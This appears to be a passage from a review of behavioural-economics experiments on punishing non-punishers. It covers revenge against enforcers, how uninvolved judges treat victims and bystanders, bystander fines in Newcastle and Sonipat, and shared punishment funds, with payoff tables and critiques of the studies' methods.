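The Tianjin results for non-punishers are the opposite of those from Rennes. Players who punished more in the first stage lost more in the second, whether their targets had contributed less or more than they had. In several analyses, players who had spared a low contributor received significantly less second-stage punishment than others. Fu and colleagues also ran a version modelled on the Rennes condition in which players couldn't see their own punishers. There too, non-punishers tended to be punished least, if there was any difference.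 The students behaved much like European and American participants in earlier research in most respects, so a general cultural difference is a weak explanation for the disagreement with Rennes.

### What teams discussed before hitting back

The York experiment also provides some evidence on why people take revenge, because Kamei and Tabero recorded the discussions of players who decided in teams. Of their 336 students, 168 could punish, with 48 playing as individuals and 120 in teams of three. Team members had a minute to chat before each decision, then each submitted a number, and the median became the team's choice.

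People who had punished below-average contributors lost slightly fewer points to revenge than other punishers did. This difference came from the individuals, among whom the two groups lost an average of 1.93 and 2.93 points respectively. Among teams the order was reversed, with losses of 1.73 and 1.33 points, so talking the decision over didn't make revenge better targeted.

Two coders independently labelled the motives in the chat logs. The only label that predicted revenge was a suggestion to retaliate for an emotional reason. This is consistent with revenge being an angry reaction, but the label combines the emotion with the proposal to act on it. Teams that discuss retaliating will often do it whatever their reason, so the result is better evidence that anger accompanied revenge than that anger caused it.

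Free riders may also retaliate to deter punishment in later rounds, a motive that disappears in the last round. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that players spent less in the last round than in earlier ones on punishing those who had punished low contributors, but no less on punishing those who had punished high contributors. Some revenge against enforcers thus seems to have been an attempt to deter them, while players acted against misdirected punishment even when they had nothing left to gain.

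### Why the same rule can help or harm

When players could punish only those who had punished them, cooperation suffered badly in Rennes and London, somewhat at Brown, and not in Tianjin. Full information, which let everyone see and punish everyone, was followed by lower contributions in Rennes, higher contributions at Brown and no significant change in Tianjin, so it does not reliably raise contributions. One reason for the different results may be that players in Rennes received new labels every round, whereas those at Brown and in Tianjin kept theirs and saw a history. With lasting labels, a player can build a reputation for punishing fairly, and a free rider can see that the same people punish other free riders too.

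The chance to retaliate later also changes how people punish in the first stage. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) studied a game with many possible punishment stages and found no punishment of more cooperative players in the first one. They concluded that people who punish cooperators in one-stage games are mostly retaliating in advance. With only one stage, a free rider who expects a cooperator to punish him has to retaliate before he knows whether she will, whereas a later stage lets him wait and see. Some punishment of cooperators in one-stage games may therefore not reflect hostility to cooperation.

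More time doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) gave groups a long horizon and few limits on whom players could punish or when. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the published version of that study, groups played 30 rounds with no evidence that punishment raised their earnings.

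Written messages helped more. Andrighetto and colleagues had 192 students in Valencia play in fixed groups, with each player keeping the same label throughout. In ten of the rounds, players could punish and be punished back. Some could attach a message to a punishment, stating how much people should contribute and why. Others had to write to anyone they punished in the second stage. Either form of communication raised contributions and earnings above those of groups without messages, and combining the two added nothing further. From a message, David can learn that Anna is objecting to his free riding and isn't simply attacking him. He can't tell this from a 12-point deduction alone.

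### Victims make ambiguous judges

When Ben fines Clara in one of these games, David's free riding has already cost Ben money, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether she failed in a duty. If Clara doesn't punish David, Ben must either pay to do it himself or risk losing more in the next round. He could therefore be fining Clara because he is angry that she left the expense to him, or because he wants to even out earnings, as discussed earlier, without believing that people in general ought to punish free riders.

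The opposite result, in which nobody fines Clara, is just as hard to interpret. Ben may disapprove of her but decide against fining her, either because he has already paid to punish David or because she could take revenge in a later round. In a revenge-only game, the rules don't allow him to fine her.

Failing to punish is also too common to stand out. In Kamei and Putterman's experiment, the average participant used the first punishment stage in only 7.7% of rounds. Often there was nothing to punish. Members of the most successful groups contributed more than 18 of their 20 points on average, so they had few chances to learn who would let a serious free rider go unpunished. Researchers analyzing such data have to pick out the rare rounds in which someone deserved punishment, one person could have punished them but didn't, and the others noticed.

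These games are much better at measuring how people treat a punisher they live or work with than at measuring whether they condemn someone for not punishing. For Anna, it makes little difference whether her second-stage losses come from David's anger or a bystander's disapproval, since she loses more by punishing either way. To find out whether people condemn Clara for doing nothing, an experimenter has to ask someone who lost nothing to David and holds no grudge against anyone, as later experiments with uninvolved observers did.

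## Judging victims and bystanders who do not punish

Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *When do we punish people who don't?*, asked people to judge someone who had not punished an offender. In both paid games and written scenarios, participants punished bystanders who did nothing. They were consistently more lenient towards victims who did nothing, and in some studies didn't punish them at all. The finding about bystanders is the main challenge to the view that people don't punish non-punishers.

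The researchers wanted to know when people regard punishing as a duty. Most people approve of giving to charity without thinking that everyone must do it, so it isn't enough to ask whether people like punishers. If they penalise someone for not punishing, they evidently think that person should have punished. To adapt an example from the study, a company that fires a manager for tolerating her staff's misconduct treats discipline as part of her job. The absence of a penalty doesn't show that people see no duty, since they may believe in one and not bother to penalise those who neglect it.

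### One offender, one possible punisher, one judge

Jillian Jordan described the paid game in an interview with Kambiz Tavana. One player takes money from another. In one version the victim can fine the taker, and in the other only a third person, who lost nothing, can do so. A fourth person sees this and decides whether to punish whoever could impose the fine.

Suppose David takes money from Ben, and only one person, either Ben or a bystander named Clara, can fine him. If that person does nothing, David goes unpunished, and Emma, who is not involved, decides whether to punish that person for letting him off. The repeated group games had no uninvolved judge like Emma. Participants in Emma's position were much more likely to punish the bystander than the victim.

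The written scenarios gave the same result without any money changing hands. In one, John is at a coffee shop when somebody vandalises property, and he does nothing. Participants thought he deserved more condemnation if the property belonged to someone else than if it was his own.

Jordan added that there was not much second-order punishment in either version of the game, only considerably more of it for bystanders. That matters for whether it would change anyone's behaviour. A bystander who cares only about money will punish if

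(q₀ − q₁) × F > c

where q₀ is her chance of a fine if she does nothing, q₁ her chance of a fine if she punishes, F the size of that fine and c the cost of punishing. If it costs Clara 4 points to punish David and Emma's fine would be 10, Emma has to be 40 percentage points more likely to fine her for doing nothing than for acting. People can clearly disapprove of passive bystanders and still fall well short of that.

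Critics have also questioned whether bystanders in experiments punish offenders because they want to or because the experimenter has given them little else to do. The same doubt applies to Emma. But she makes the same single decision in both versions, so a lack of alternatives could explain how much she punishes but not why she treats Ben more leniently than Clara.

### Why a victim may let the matter drop

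Jordan's explanation depends on whom the punishment benefits. A victim who retaliates is mainly protecting himself, by showing that he won't tolerate mistreatment, and people seem to regard this as optional. A bystander who punishes is defending somebody else, which people come closer to seeing as an obligation. On this account, Ben can forgive David or decide that a quarrel isn't worth it without failing anybody, but Clara can't forgive David on Ben's behalf.

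Jordan also mentions that by punishing David, Clara shows that she cares about Ben and is willing to prevent wrongdoing towards others. If Clara does nothing, Emma may conclude that she doesn't care. Ben's inaction is less informative. He may be forgiving, timid or too well off to mind the loss, and none of these suggests that he would treat other people badly.

The difference between victims and bystanders fits both ideas, so it can't show which is right. The two ideas would predict different responses if Emma had other evidence of Clara's character. Suppose Clara lets David off but gives Ben some of her own money. Emma should still fine Clara if she objects to a neglected duty to punish, but she has little reason to if she objects to apparent indifference. Jordan described related evidence about punishers from the study *Signaling When No One Is Watching*. People who had already had a chance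 to share money were less inclined to punish a wrongdoer, apparently because sharing was a better way to look good. That suggests people treat punishing as a sign of good character, but it doesn't show that judges penalise inaction for the same reason.

Emma may also want to even out earnings, as players in the earlier games may have done. If everyone starts with 10 points and David takes 5 from Ben, she has a reason to take points from Clara, who still has 10, but none to take them from Ben. An experimenter can rule this out by restoring Ben's 5 points before Emma decides. The coffee-shop scenario counts against this explanation, because participants there judged how much condemnation John deserved and had no earnings to even out. They may still have judged him less harshly out of sympathy when the damaged property was his, but sympathy for victims would not explain why people condemn bystanders.

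### Bystanders who answer to a judge

Jordan concluded from the results that bystanders should punish more when they know that others expect it and that their reputation is at stake. The same pressure should have little effect on victims, who mostly retaliate for reasons of their own. Krügel and Maaser (2020), in *Cooperation and Norm-Enforcement under Impartial vs. Competitive Sanctions*, tested something close to the prediction about bystanders with 168 people in Hamburg.

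Three players, with 20 points each, played a public goods game in which every point contributed returned half a point to each of them. A bystander with 30 points saw the contributions and could punish the players, removing 2 points for each point she spent. In the baseline version, nobody judged her. In a second version, a fourth person said whether he agreed with what she had done. Disagreeing cost him nothing and cut her payoff for the round to 5 points, however much she had spent. In a third version, two bystanders each proposed punishments, the players voted, and the loser received 5 points. Everyone played 20 rounds, each with a new group.

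| Average per round | Nobody judges the bystander | A fourth person judges her | Players choose between two bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, out of 20 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Punishment points per player | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Bystanders who punished nobody | 52% | 16% | 39% |
| Earnings per player | 21.3 | 22.0 | 23.4 |

Bystanders punished significantly more when they were accountable to a fourth person, and they directed more of the punishment at low contributors and less at high contributors. Players who contributed at least 8 points less than their group's average received 6.4 punishment points, compared with 2.6 in the baseline. Players who contributed more than average received 0.25, compared with 0.51. Suppose two players contribute 16 points each and the third contributes nothing. The free rider gains 8 points by not matching them. In the baseline he would typically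 lose about 5 points to punishment and still profit from free riding, but with a judge present he would lose nearly 13.

It is less clear that the judges were punishing inaction. They agreed with 80% of the decisions they saw. Krügel and Maaser found that approval rose with the total amount of punishment, but punishing every below-average contributor had no significant effect of its own. The share of decisions that each kind of judge accepted can be calculated from their published figures.

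| Players the bystander punished | Approved by the fourth person | Chosen in the players' vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 54% |
| One | 80% | 63% |
| Two | 82% | 31% |
| All three | 94% | 4% |

Judges disapproved of bystanders who punished nobody 28% of the time, compared with 18% for bystanders who punished somebody. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, because there were only 39 cases of complete inaction and the same 12 people made all 240 judgements. Some of the 39 groups may also have contained no free rider, in which case the bystander was right to do nothing and the judge had no reason to object. Disapproval of bystanders who did spare a free rider could therefore have been higher than 28%.

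Taken at face value, these rates justified spending only roughly 3 points on punishment, since that was the value of reducing the risk of losing 25 points by 10 percentage points. Bystanders who punished anyone spent about 6 on average. Perhaps they expected more disapproval than there was, or disliked free riding enough to pay for part of the punishment themselves. They may also have punished more because someone was watching. Krügel and Maaser cite an experiment by Kurzban and colleagues in which bystanders punished much less when their choice was completely anonymous than when the experimenter would learn it. The Hamburg experiment had no version in which a fourth person watched but couldn't cut the bystander's payoff, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the audience.

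Krügel and Maaser's model may explain why the fourth person favoured heavy punishment. In this model, people get some satisfaction from seeing free riders punished, but each additional point of punishment adds less. The bystander pays for the points, so she stops when the next one is no longer worth its cost to her. The fourth person, who judges her, pays nothing, so he would like her to continue until another point adds no satisfaction. He will therefore tend to find bystanders too lenient even if he cares about free riding no more than they do.

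The players, who stood to lose from punishment, judged very differently. One of two proposals won each vote, so a bystander with no advantage would win half the time. Proposals to punish nobody won slightly more often than that, and proposals to punish a single player, nearly always the lowest contributor, won most often. Whether people hold inaction against a bystander therefore seems to depend on who is judging. A majority of players can agree to punish the worst free rider, but they don't want to elect someone who will punish them too.

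The fourth person's supervision was also expensive. The three players together earned about 2 points more per round than in the baseline, which could easily be due to chance. The bystander spent about 2 points more on punishing them, and then lost roughly another 4 points per round on average because of disapproval. Under the vote, contributions rose almost as much with hardly any extra punishment, and players earned significantly more than in either of the other versions.

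### In a public goods game, every non-punisher is a victim

The difference between victims and bystanders could reconcile these results with the experiments that found no punishment of non-punishers. David's free riding in the earlier four-player example costs Clara money too, so she is one of his victims. Kiyonari and Barclay's direct comparison therefore tested whether people punish a victim who doesn't retaliate, the case in which Martin and colleagues found the least second-order punishment. In the group games at Brown, in Tianjin and in Rennes, the non-punishers were also victims. Players in Rennes did put some pressure on them, but this is consistent with Martin and colleagues' findings, in which victims who didn't punish were punished weakly in some experiments and not at all in others.

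Krügel and Maaser note that most research on higher-order punishment has concerned victims who can punish, and Kamei, Sharma and Walker only later studied several bystanders who could punish one another. The common summary that people don't punish non-punishers may therefore hold only for victims, the kind of non-punisher that most experiments studied.

This reconciliation is an inference that neither experiment in this section tested. Martin and colleagues compared victims with bystanders, but in a game with one taker and one victim. Krügel and Maaser used a public goods game, but their fourth person judged only bystanders, so the results don't show how he would have judged a player who spared a free rider.

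Other differences between the experiments could also explain the conflicting results. Kiyonari and Barclay's students had lost money to the free rider, whereas Emma had lost nothing to David. In their experiment, the non-punisher had a partner who punished the free rider anyway, whereas Clara was the only person who could have fined David. But being the only possible punisher can't be enough to attract blame, because people treated Ben leniently when he was the victim and no one else could punish.

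Jordan's explanation fits the group games less well than it first appears. In her game, a victim who retaliates mainly helps himself. In a public goods game, David harms Anna and Ben as well as Clara, so Clara is both a victim and a bystander, and punishing him may protect all three of them. People who think bystanders ought to defend others should therefore expect Clara to punish David, though perhaps less strongly than they would expect it of an outsider. Kiyonari and Barclay's students had no such expectation, which Jordan's explanation can account for only if people see any victim's punishment as personal revenge, even when it protects the whole group. That is easier to believe of their single-round game, in which punishment could not protect anyone.

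An experimenter could test whether being a victim explains the leniency by having an uninvolved judge assess two people who spare the same free rider in a repeated public goods game, one a group member and the other an outsider. Each would be the only person able to punish, at the same cost, and the experimenter would make up the group member's loss so that both had the same amount of money. If the judge fined only the outsider, being a victim would explain the leniency. If the judge fined both equally, something else would have to explain the earlier results, perhaps that the judges were victims themselves or that somebody else had already punished the free rider.

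## Three bystanders who can punish one another in the United Kingdom and India

In the bystander experiments described so far, only one person's punishment took effect, so bystanders could not leave the punishing to someone else. When several people witness the same offence, each can wait for the others to act, and bystanders face the same second-order problem as the members of a group. *Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) reports the first experiment in which several bystanders could punish one another for how they had treated an offender. Bystanders in both Newcastle, in England, and Sonipat, in northern India, often punished those who had been more lenient than themselves, but betraying a partner became less profitable than cooperating only in Newcastle.

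### One betrayal and three witnesses

The participants were 516 people at two universities, in 120 groups. Two members of each group played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each had 40 points and chose whether to send 16 to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points sent. If David and Ben are the players, they earn the following:

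| | Ben cooperates (sends) | Ben defects (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| David cooperates | 72 each | David 24, Ben 88 |
| David defects | David 88, Ben 24 | 40 each |

Each bystander had 60 points, whatever the players did. Bystanders could spend up to 10 points on punishing each player, in steps of 2, and each point spent took 3 points from the player. Under the strategy method, they decided in advance how much to punish a cooperator and a defector, both when the player's partner had cooperated and when the partner had defected.

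Some groups had one bystander and others had three. In a third version, three bystanders punished the players and could then fine one another at the same price. They all knew this from the start. Each bystander went through 30 situations describing what the players had done and how much the other two bystanders had spent on punishing them. One or two of the situations had happened in the group and counted for money. A computer had made up the rest, and the bystanders didn't know which were which. The game then ended, so nobody could take revenge for a fine, whereas players in the repeated group games often did.

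### How much punishment makes betrayal unprofitable

If Ben cooperates, David gains 88 − 72 = 16 points by defecting. Each punishment point takes 3 from him, so the three bystanders must spend more than 16 ÷ 3 = 5.33 points in total, or about 1.8 each, to make him worse off for defecting. If Anna, Clara and Emma each spend 2, David loses 18 points and ends up with 70, slightly less than the 72 he would have had by cooperating. If Clara keeps her 2 points, he ends up with 76 and still gains by defecting. In the earlier public goods example, Anna and Ben had already punished David more than enough without Clara, but here her punishment is needed too.

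This calculation assumes that bystanders leave the players alone when both cooperate. If they don't, cooperating is worth less too, and the condition becomes

points spent on a defector who betrayed a cooperator − points spent on each of two cooperators > 5.33

The table gives average totals per group, calculated from the players' average payoffs after punishment. A minus sign in the last column means that defecting against a cooperator was no longer profitable.

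| Version | Spent on the defector | Spent on each of two cooperators | Difference (must exceed 5.33) | Gain from defecting against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle, one bystander | 3.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Newcastle, three bystanders | 7.3 | 1.3 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Newcastle, three who can fine each other | 10.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −6.4 |
| Sonipat, one bystander | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 12.2 |
| Sonipat, three bystanders | 6.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
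| Sonipat, three who can fine each other | 5.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

In Newcastle, a single bystander didn't spend enough to deter David. With three bystanders, each spent significantly less, about 2.4 points instead of 3.9, so they did leave some of the punishing to one another. Together they still spent nearly twice as much as one bystander, enough that cooperators and defectors didn't earn significantly different amounts when their partner cooperated. When the three could fine one another, each spent about 3.3 points, not significantly less than a bystander acting alone, and defecting against a cooperator became significantly less profitable than cooperating.

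Going from one bystander to three made defecting 7.8 points less attractive, and letting the three fine one another made it a further 4.4 points less attractive. The effect of the fines is also less certain, because Kamei and colleagues mainly compared the two three-bystander versions with the single-bystander version, not with each other. A defector who betrayed a cooperator kept 66 points on average without fines and 58 with them. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it could be due to chance, although the bystanders' individual decisions are clearer evidence of an effect in the same direction.

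A single bystander in Sonipat spent only about a third as much on punishing the defector as one in Newcastle. Three bystanders together almost removed the gain from defecting, but being able to fine one another brought them no closer to removing it. When they could do so, they spent 5.5 points on punishing the defector, which would have been just enough if they had not also spent 2.7 points on punishing each of two cooperators.

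Bystanders in Sonipat showed no sign of leaving punishment to others. In an earlier version of *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2023) reported that Indian bystanders punished offenders significantly more when other bystanders were present. In the 2025 version, most of the increases are not significant. The clearest exception is the increase in punishment of players who had both cooperated, whom bystanders in Sonipat never punished when acting alone.

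### When cooperating becomes worthwhile

The next table shows what David earned on average, after punishment, in the version with fines.

| | Newcastle, Ben cooperates | Newcastle, Ben defects | Sonipat, Ben cooperates | Sonipat, Ben defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David cooperates | 64.4 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 17.7 |
| David defects | 58.0 | 26.4 | 71.5 | 28.9 |

In Newcastle, David does best by doing the same as Ben. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing his choice alone. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. In Sonipat, David earns more by defecting no matter what Ben does, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

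Even in Newcastle, cooperating is a gamble. Compared with defecting, it earns David 6.4 points more if Ben cooperates and 9.4 less if Ben defects. He should therefore cooperate only if he thinks the chance that Ben will do so is above

9.4 ÷ (9.4 + 6.4) ≈ 59%

In this version, 63% of the players cooperated, so cooperating was worth about half a point more than defecting on average. Based on earlier stag hunt experiments, Kamei and colleagues estimate that more than 70% of players would cooperate with incentives like these.

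The players' behaviour didn't follow the incentives. In Newcastle, 67% cooperated when there was one bystander, 81% when there were three, and 63% when the three could fine one another. None of these differences is significant. The rates in Sonipat were 47%, 55% and 58%. Players chose before anyone punished them and played only once, so they couldn't learn from experience how the bystanders behaved. Those in Newcastle said they expected each bystander to punish about as much in each of the three versions. They didn't foresee that bystanders would punish less when there were three of them, or that fines would reverse this.

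A single round is a good way to measure how willing people are to punish when they gain nothing from it, but it can't show whether the punishment is worth its cost. With more rounds, if players learned to cooperate, bystanders might seldom need to punish anyone, and the savings could be large. But bystanders could also retaliate against those who had fined them.

### Fines for leniency and fines for punishing cooperators

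Kamei and colleagues distinguish two kinds of second-order punishment that should support cooperation. "Punishment enforcement for omission" means fining a bystander who spent less than you did on punishing a defector. "Punishment enforcement for commission" means fining a bystander who spent more than you did on punishing a cooperator. Both definitions are relative to your own spending, so if Anna spent 6 points on punishing David, a defector, and Clara spent 2, Anna's fine on Clara counts as punishing an omission even though Clara did punish him.

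The table shows how often bystanders imposed a fine when they had the chance. The last two columns give estimates of how many more points they spent fining such targets than fining other bystanders in the same situation. The estimates come from a statistical model that accounts for the many decisions to spend nothing, and they are larger than the average differences in points actually spent.

| What the other bystander did | Fined, Newcastle | Fined, Sonipat | Extra points, Newcastle | Extra points, Sonipat |
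|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent less on a defector who betrayed a cooperator | 55% | 61% | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Spent less on one of two defectors | 47% | 45% | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Spent more on one of two cooperators | 48% | 26% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Spent more on a cooperator whose partner defected | 45% | 30% | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Bystanders in both Newcastle and Sonipat clearly singled out those who had been lenient towards a defector who betrayed a cooperator. In Newcastle, they also clearly singled out those who had punished one of two cooperators. The other two Newcastle estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and the other three Sonipat estimates are not significant even at that level.

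These fines could exceed what a lenient bystander saved. The smallest possible fine cost the bystander imposing it 2 points and took 6 from the one fined. If Anna and Emma both spent more than Clara on punishing a betraying defector in Newcastle, each had a 55% chance of fining her, so Clara lost at least 2 × 0.55 × 6 = 6.6 points on average. The average bystander there spent 3.3 points on punishing such a defector. Clara therefore lost more by sparing him than she saved, unless she would have received nearly as many fines anyway.

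By the same calculation, leniency was an even worse choice in Sonipat, where it cost at least 7.3 points and saved 1.8. Yet bystanders there did not punish defectors more when they could fine one another. Evidently, people's willingness to punish non-punishers is not enough to increase the punishment of offenders. Bystanders also have to expect a fine for leniency and care about it, and those in Sonipat may not have foreseen how their peers would react.

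Kamei and colleagues suggest that second-order punishment failed in Sonipat because bystanders there didn't single out those who punished cooperators. The amounts bystanders spent on punishment give this explanation little support. When both players cooperated, bystanders spent about as much punishing each of them in Newcastle (2.5 points) as in Sonipat (2.7 points). The Newcastle figure was higher than the 1.3 points bystanders spent there when they couldn't fine one another, though the difference could be due to chance. The two places differed mainly in how much bystanders spent punishing a player who defected against a cooperator, which was 10 points in Newcastle and 5.5 in Sonipat.

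The made-up situations are another reason for caution. The computer chose the other bystanders' spending at random, so participants often judged people who had punished cooperators heavily, which real bystanders rarely did. In Newcastle, another bystander had spent more than the judge on punishing a cooperator in 1,209 cases, but less than the judge on punishing a defector in only 357. Kamei and colleagues repeated the analysis using only situations that had arisen in at least one group, and the main patterns remained.

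Disapproval was also cheap to express, because in effect only two answers in 30 counted for money. Each decision to spend 2 points on a fine therefore cost a bystander 0.13 points on average, or less than three pence in Newcastle. A fine that counted still cost the full 2 points, but people might fine less if they had to pay for every fine.

### Dislike of inequality and conformity to a norm

The experiment also tested two explanations of why bystanders punish. The first is a theory by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal earnings. A person's satisfaction is

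own points − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

where α and β measure how much she dislikes being worse off and better off than others. Suppose David has betrayed Ben, so that David has 88 points, Ben 24 and a single bystander 60. Each point she spends on David reduces his lead over her by 2 and her lead over Ben by 1. Averaged over the two players, this is worth α + β/2 to her, so she will punish David if that is more than 1, the cost of the point.

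With three bystanders, she compares herself with four people, so David's lead counts for less in the average. If the other two bystanders have spent more than she has, spending a point also reduces her lead over them, and she will punish if α/2 + 3β/4 is more than 1. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.25 would punish David if she were the only bystander (1.125) but not if there were two others (0.69). The theory therefore predicts that each bystander will punish less when there are three. If all three behave alike, it also predicts that they won't fine one another, because their earnings are equal and a fine would make them unequal. The possibility of fines should then make no difference.

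In the other explanation, people want to conform to what others do. If p̄ is the average that other bystanders spend and φ measures how strongly a person wants to conform, the simplest version has her spend

p = p̄ − 1/(2φ)

With φ = 0.5, she spends 1 point less than the others. Kamei and colleagues also assume that people regard it as normal to punish defectors and spare cooperators, and that they will fine bystanders who do otherwise. This theory predicts that the presence of other bystanders will weaken punishment and that the possibility of fines will strengthen it again, as happened in Newcastle.

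The fines for leniency could also reflect a dislike of inequality, because bystanders spent different amounts. If Anna spends 6 points on punishing David and Clara spends nothing, Anna has 54 points and Clara 60. If Anna then spends 2 points on fining Clara, the gap falls from 6 points to 2. Anna may only want to even out their earnings, a possibility that also complicates several of the earlier experiments.

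The situations in which both players cooperated separate the two motives. A bystander who punishes a cooperator ends up poorer than one who doesn't, so someone who wanted equal earnings would fine the bystander who didn't punish. Bystanders in Newcastle did the opposite, which suggests that they disapproved of punishing cooperators. Those in Sonipat showed no clear tendency either way, so their fines for leniency could still reflect a wish for equality.

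Conformity fits the results better, but it is also harder to contradict, because the theory takes the norm as given without explaining where it comes from. If bystanders in Sonipat punish little, a weaker norm can explain it. Kamei and colleagues therefore say only that the Indian results don't contradict the theory, and they recommend measuring what people in each country think bystanders ought to do. The formula also can't describe everyone, since not everyone can spend less than the average, and a group that followed it would eventually stop punishing.

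In the version with fines, about a quarter of the bystanders in each place punished a cooperator whose partner had defected. Neither theory explains this, because that player had done nothing wrong and had fewer points than anyone else. Spite or misunderstanding seems a more likely explanation.

### What two universities can show about two societies

Kamei and colleagues chose the two countries for their contrasting histories of family organisation. An index by the economist Benjamin Enke measures, from 0 to 1, how tightly extended families bound people's ancestors together. The United Kingdom scores 0.023 and India 0.776. Enke argued that people from societies with looser ties are more willing to punish wrongs done to others, as opposed to wrongs done to themselves. Participants' questionnaire answers differed between the countries in the expected direction, but by only 0.16 standard deviations.

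Otto (2026) notes that behaviour in cross-national cooperation experiments varies widely and that cultural background accounts for most of the variation. It is much harder to say which part of a culture matters. Among single bystanders in Newcastle, those who trusted family and neighbours much more than strangers punished defectors more. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Enke's argument, but the result comes from only about 20 people.

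The samples are also small and unusual. The comparison of single bystanders is based on 23 people in Newcastle and 19 in Sonipat. The Indian participants attended Ashoka University, a private institution that charged 825,000 rupees a year, compared with about 15,000 at the University of Delhi. Average earnings were roughly twice the minimum hourly wage in Newcastle but twice the minimum daily wage in Sonipat, so punishing someone cost much more relative to local pay in India. The students' wealth may have offset this, and Kamei and colleagues accounted for how participants ranked their family's income. But with one university in each country, they couldn't tell whether differences in the results reflected the two societies or just the two student bodies. Repeating the experiment at several universities in each country would show how much results vary within a country.

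## Shared punishment funds that fine members who do not pay in

In Newcastle and Sonipat, a lenient bystander lost money only if another bystander chose to fine her. In pool punishment, members pay into a common fund in advance, as taxpayers pay for a police force, and a fixed rule determines whom the fund fines. If the rule covers members who don't pay in, the fund fines them without another member having to choose to.

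In the experiments below, people rarely paid into funds that fined only free riders unless each token bought a lot of punishment. They paid much more readily when the fund also fined people who did not pay into it, and free riding usually fell as a result. Whether the groups also became richer depended mainly on what the fund cost to run.

### Why non-payers are easier to catch than non-punishers

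If David contributes like everyone else, Anna has nobody to punish and looks just like Clara. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), a theoretical study, points out that cooperators who would never punish anyone can spread by chance while there are no free riders, leaving the group defenceless when one appears. A fund collects money in every round, whether or not anyone has cheated, so a member who doesn't pay stands out immediately.

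A fund can also end the regress in which each level of punishment needs another to support it. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) note that the same fund fines both free riders and non-payers, so each contribution pays for both kinds of fine. But members keep paying even when there is nobody to fine, whereas individual punishers spend money only when somebody cheats.

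### A police force in the laboratory

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested such a fund, which they called the "police", with 20 groups of five. In each round, players could take a safe 40 cents or join a public goods game, in which they contributed either 50 cents or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the total among everyone who had joined. In groups with a fund, players decided whether to pay 50 cents into it before they knew what the others had contributed. Each free rider then lost €1 for every player who had paid.

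The rule changed after ten rounds of the main game. For the remaining 15, players who contributed to the common pot but not to the fund lost as much as free riders did. Previously, a player who kept her 50 cents instead of paying into the fund had the same protection as those who paid. Under the new rule, keeping the money cost her €1 if one other player had paid, and €4 if all four others had.

In the six groups that had only a fund, few players paid at first. Payments and contributions rose significantly after the change, and free riding fell. Eight other groups could use both the fund and individual punishment. Over the last ten rounds, a majority of players in these groups paid into the fund 87.5% of the time on average, and no round had three or more players punishing individually.

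The new rule always came last, so players might have paid more simply because they had more experience. The remaining six groups, which had only individual punishment, provide a check on this. When the experimenters extended that punishment to non-punishers at the same point in the game, neither contributions nor free riding changed significantly. Free riders were rare in these groups, so players seldom had the chance to refuse to punish one.

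Fining non-payers made the groups poorer, however. Average earnings fell by about a third, to roughly 51 cents per player per round. If all five players contribute, each earns

0.50 × 3.1 − 0.50 = €1.05

and paying into the fund reduces this to 55 cents, only 15 cents more than a player could earn by staying out of the game. Five players who trusted one another could have gained by abandoning the fund together, but anyone who stopped paying alone would have saved 50 cents and lost €4. Traulsen and colleagues made the fund expensive on purpose. Had it been cheap, they couldn't have told whether players wanted a stable arrangement or just a profitable one.

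### A cheaper fund, and a vote on whether to have it

The experiment that Hilbe and colleagues ran with 125 biology students in Kiel used almost the same game, but the players who paid into the fund shared its cost. If i players paid into a fund that fined non-payers, each of them paid

0.05 + 0.50 ÷ i euros

so the price was 55 cents for a single payer and 15 cents each for five. One payer was enough to set up the fund. Each offence carried a fine of €1, and a player who neither contributed nor paid therefore lost €2.

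At these prices, fining non-payers raised the share of players who contributed from 61.4% to 96.5% and average earnings from 63 to 86 cents per round. The losses in the earlier experiment thus seem to have come from the cost of the fund, not from the fines themselves. The students in Kiel also learned whether anybody had paid into the fund before they decided whether to contribute, so they knew for certain when free riding would cost them €1.

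Without fines for non-payers, the students in Kiel faced a volunteer's dilemma over who would pay for the fund. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that each selfish player would pay with probability 25.6%. A group of five would then have no payers, and so no fund, in (1 − 0.256)⁵ ≈ 23% of rounds.

After trying both kinds of fund, the students chose between them for a final 15 rounds. Fifteen groups held a secret ballot at the start, and the majority's choice applied to everyone throughout. In the other ten groups, each student chose a fund every round and played only with those who had chosen the same one.

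| | One binding vote | Individual choice every round |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that favoured fining non-payers at the start | 12 of 15 | 2 of 10 |
| Share of choices or players under such fines, all 15 rounds | 80% | 36% |
| Average earnings per round | €0.86 | €0.64 |

All ten groups of students who chose individually had earned more in the earlier rounds when the fund fined non-payers, but few students chose these fines at first. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they hoped everyone would play fair without a fund, but none of the groups managed this for all 15 rounds. The students learned from experience, and the share choosing fines for non-payers rose from about 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five.

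The ballot differed from individual choice in two ways. It fixed the choice for 15 rounds, which may have made students think further ahead, and it bound the whole group, so students knew that any fines they accepted would apply to the others too. Hilbe and colleagues consider both explanations, but they varied the two features together and can't say which mattered. A majority vote in every round would help separate their effects.

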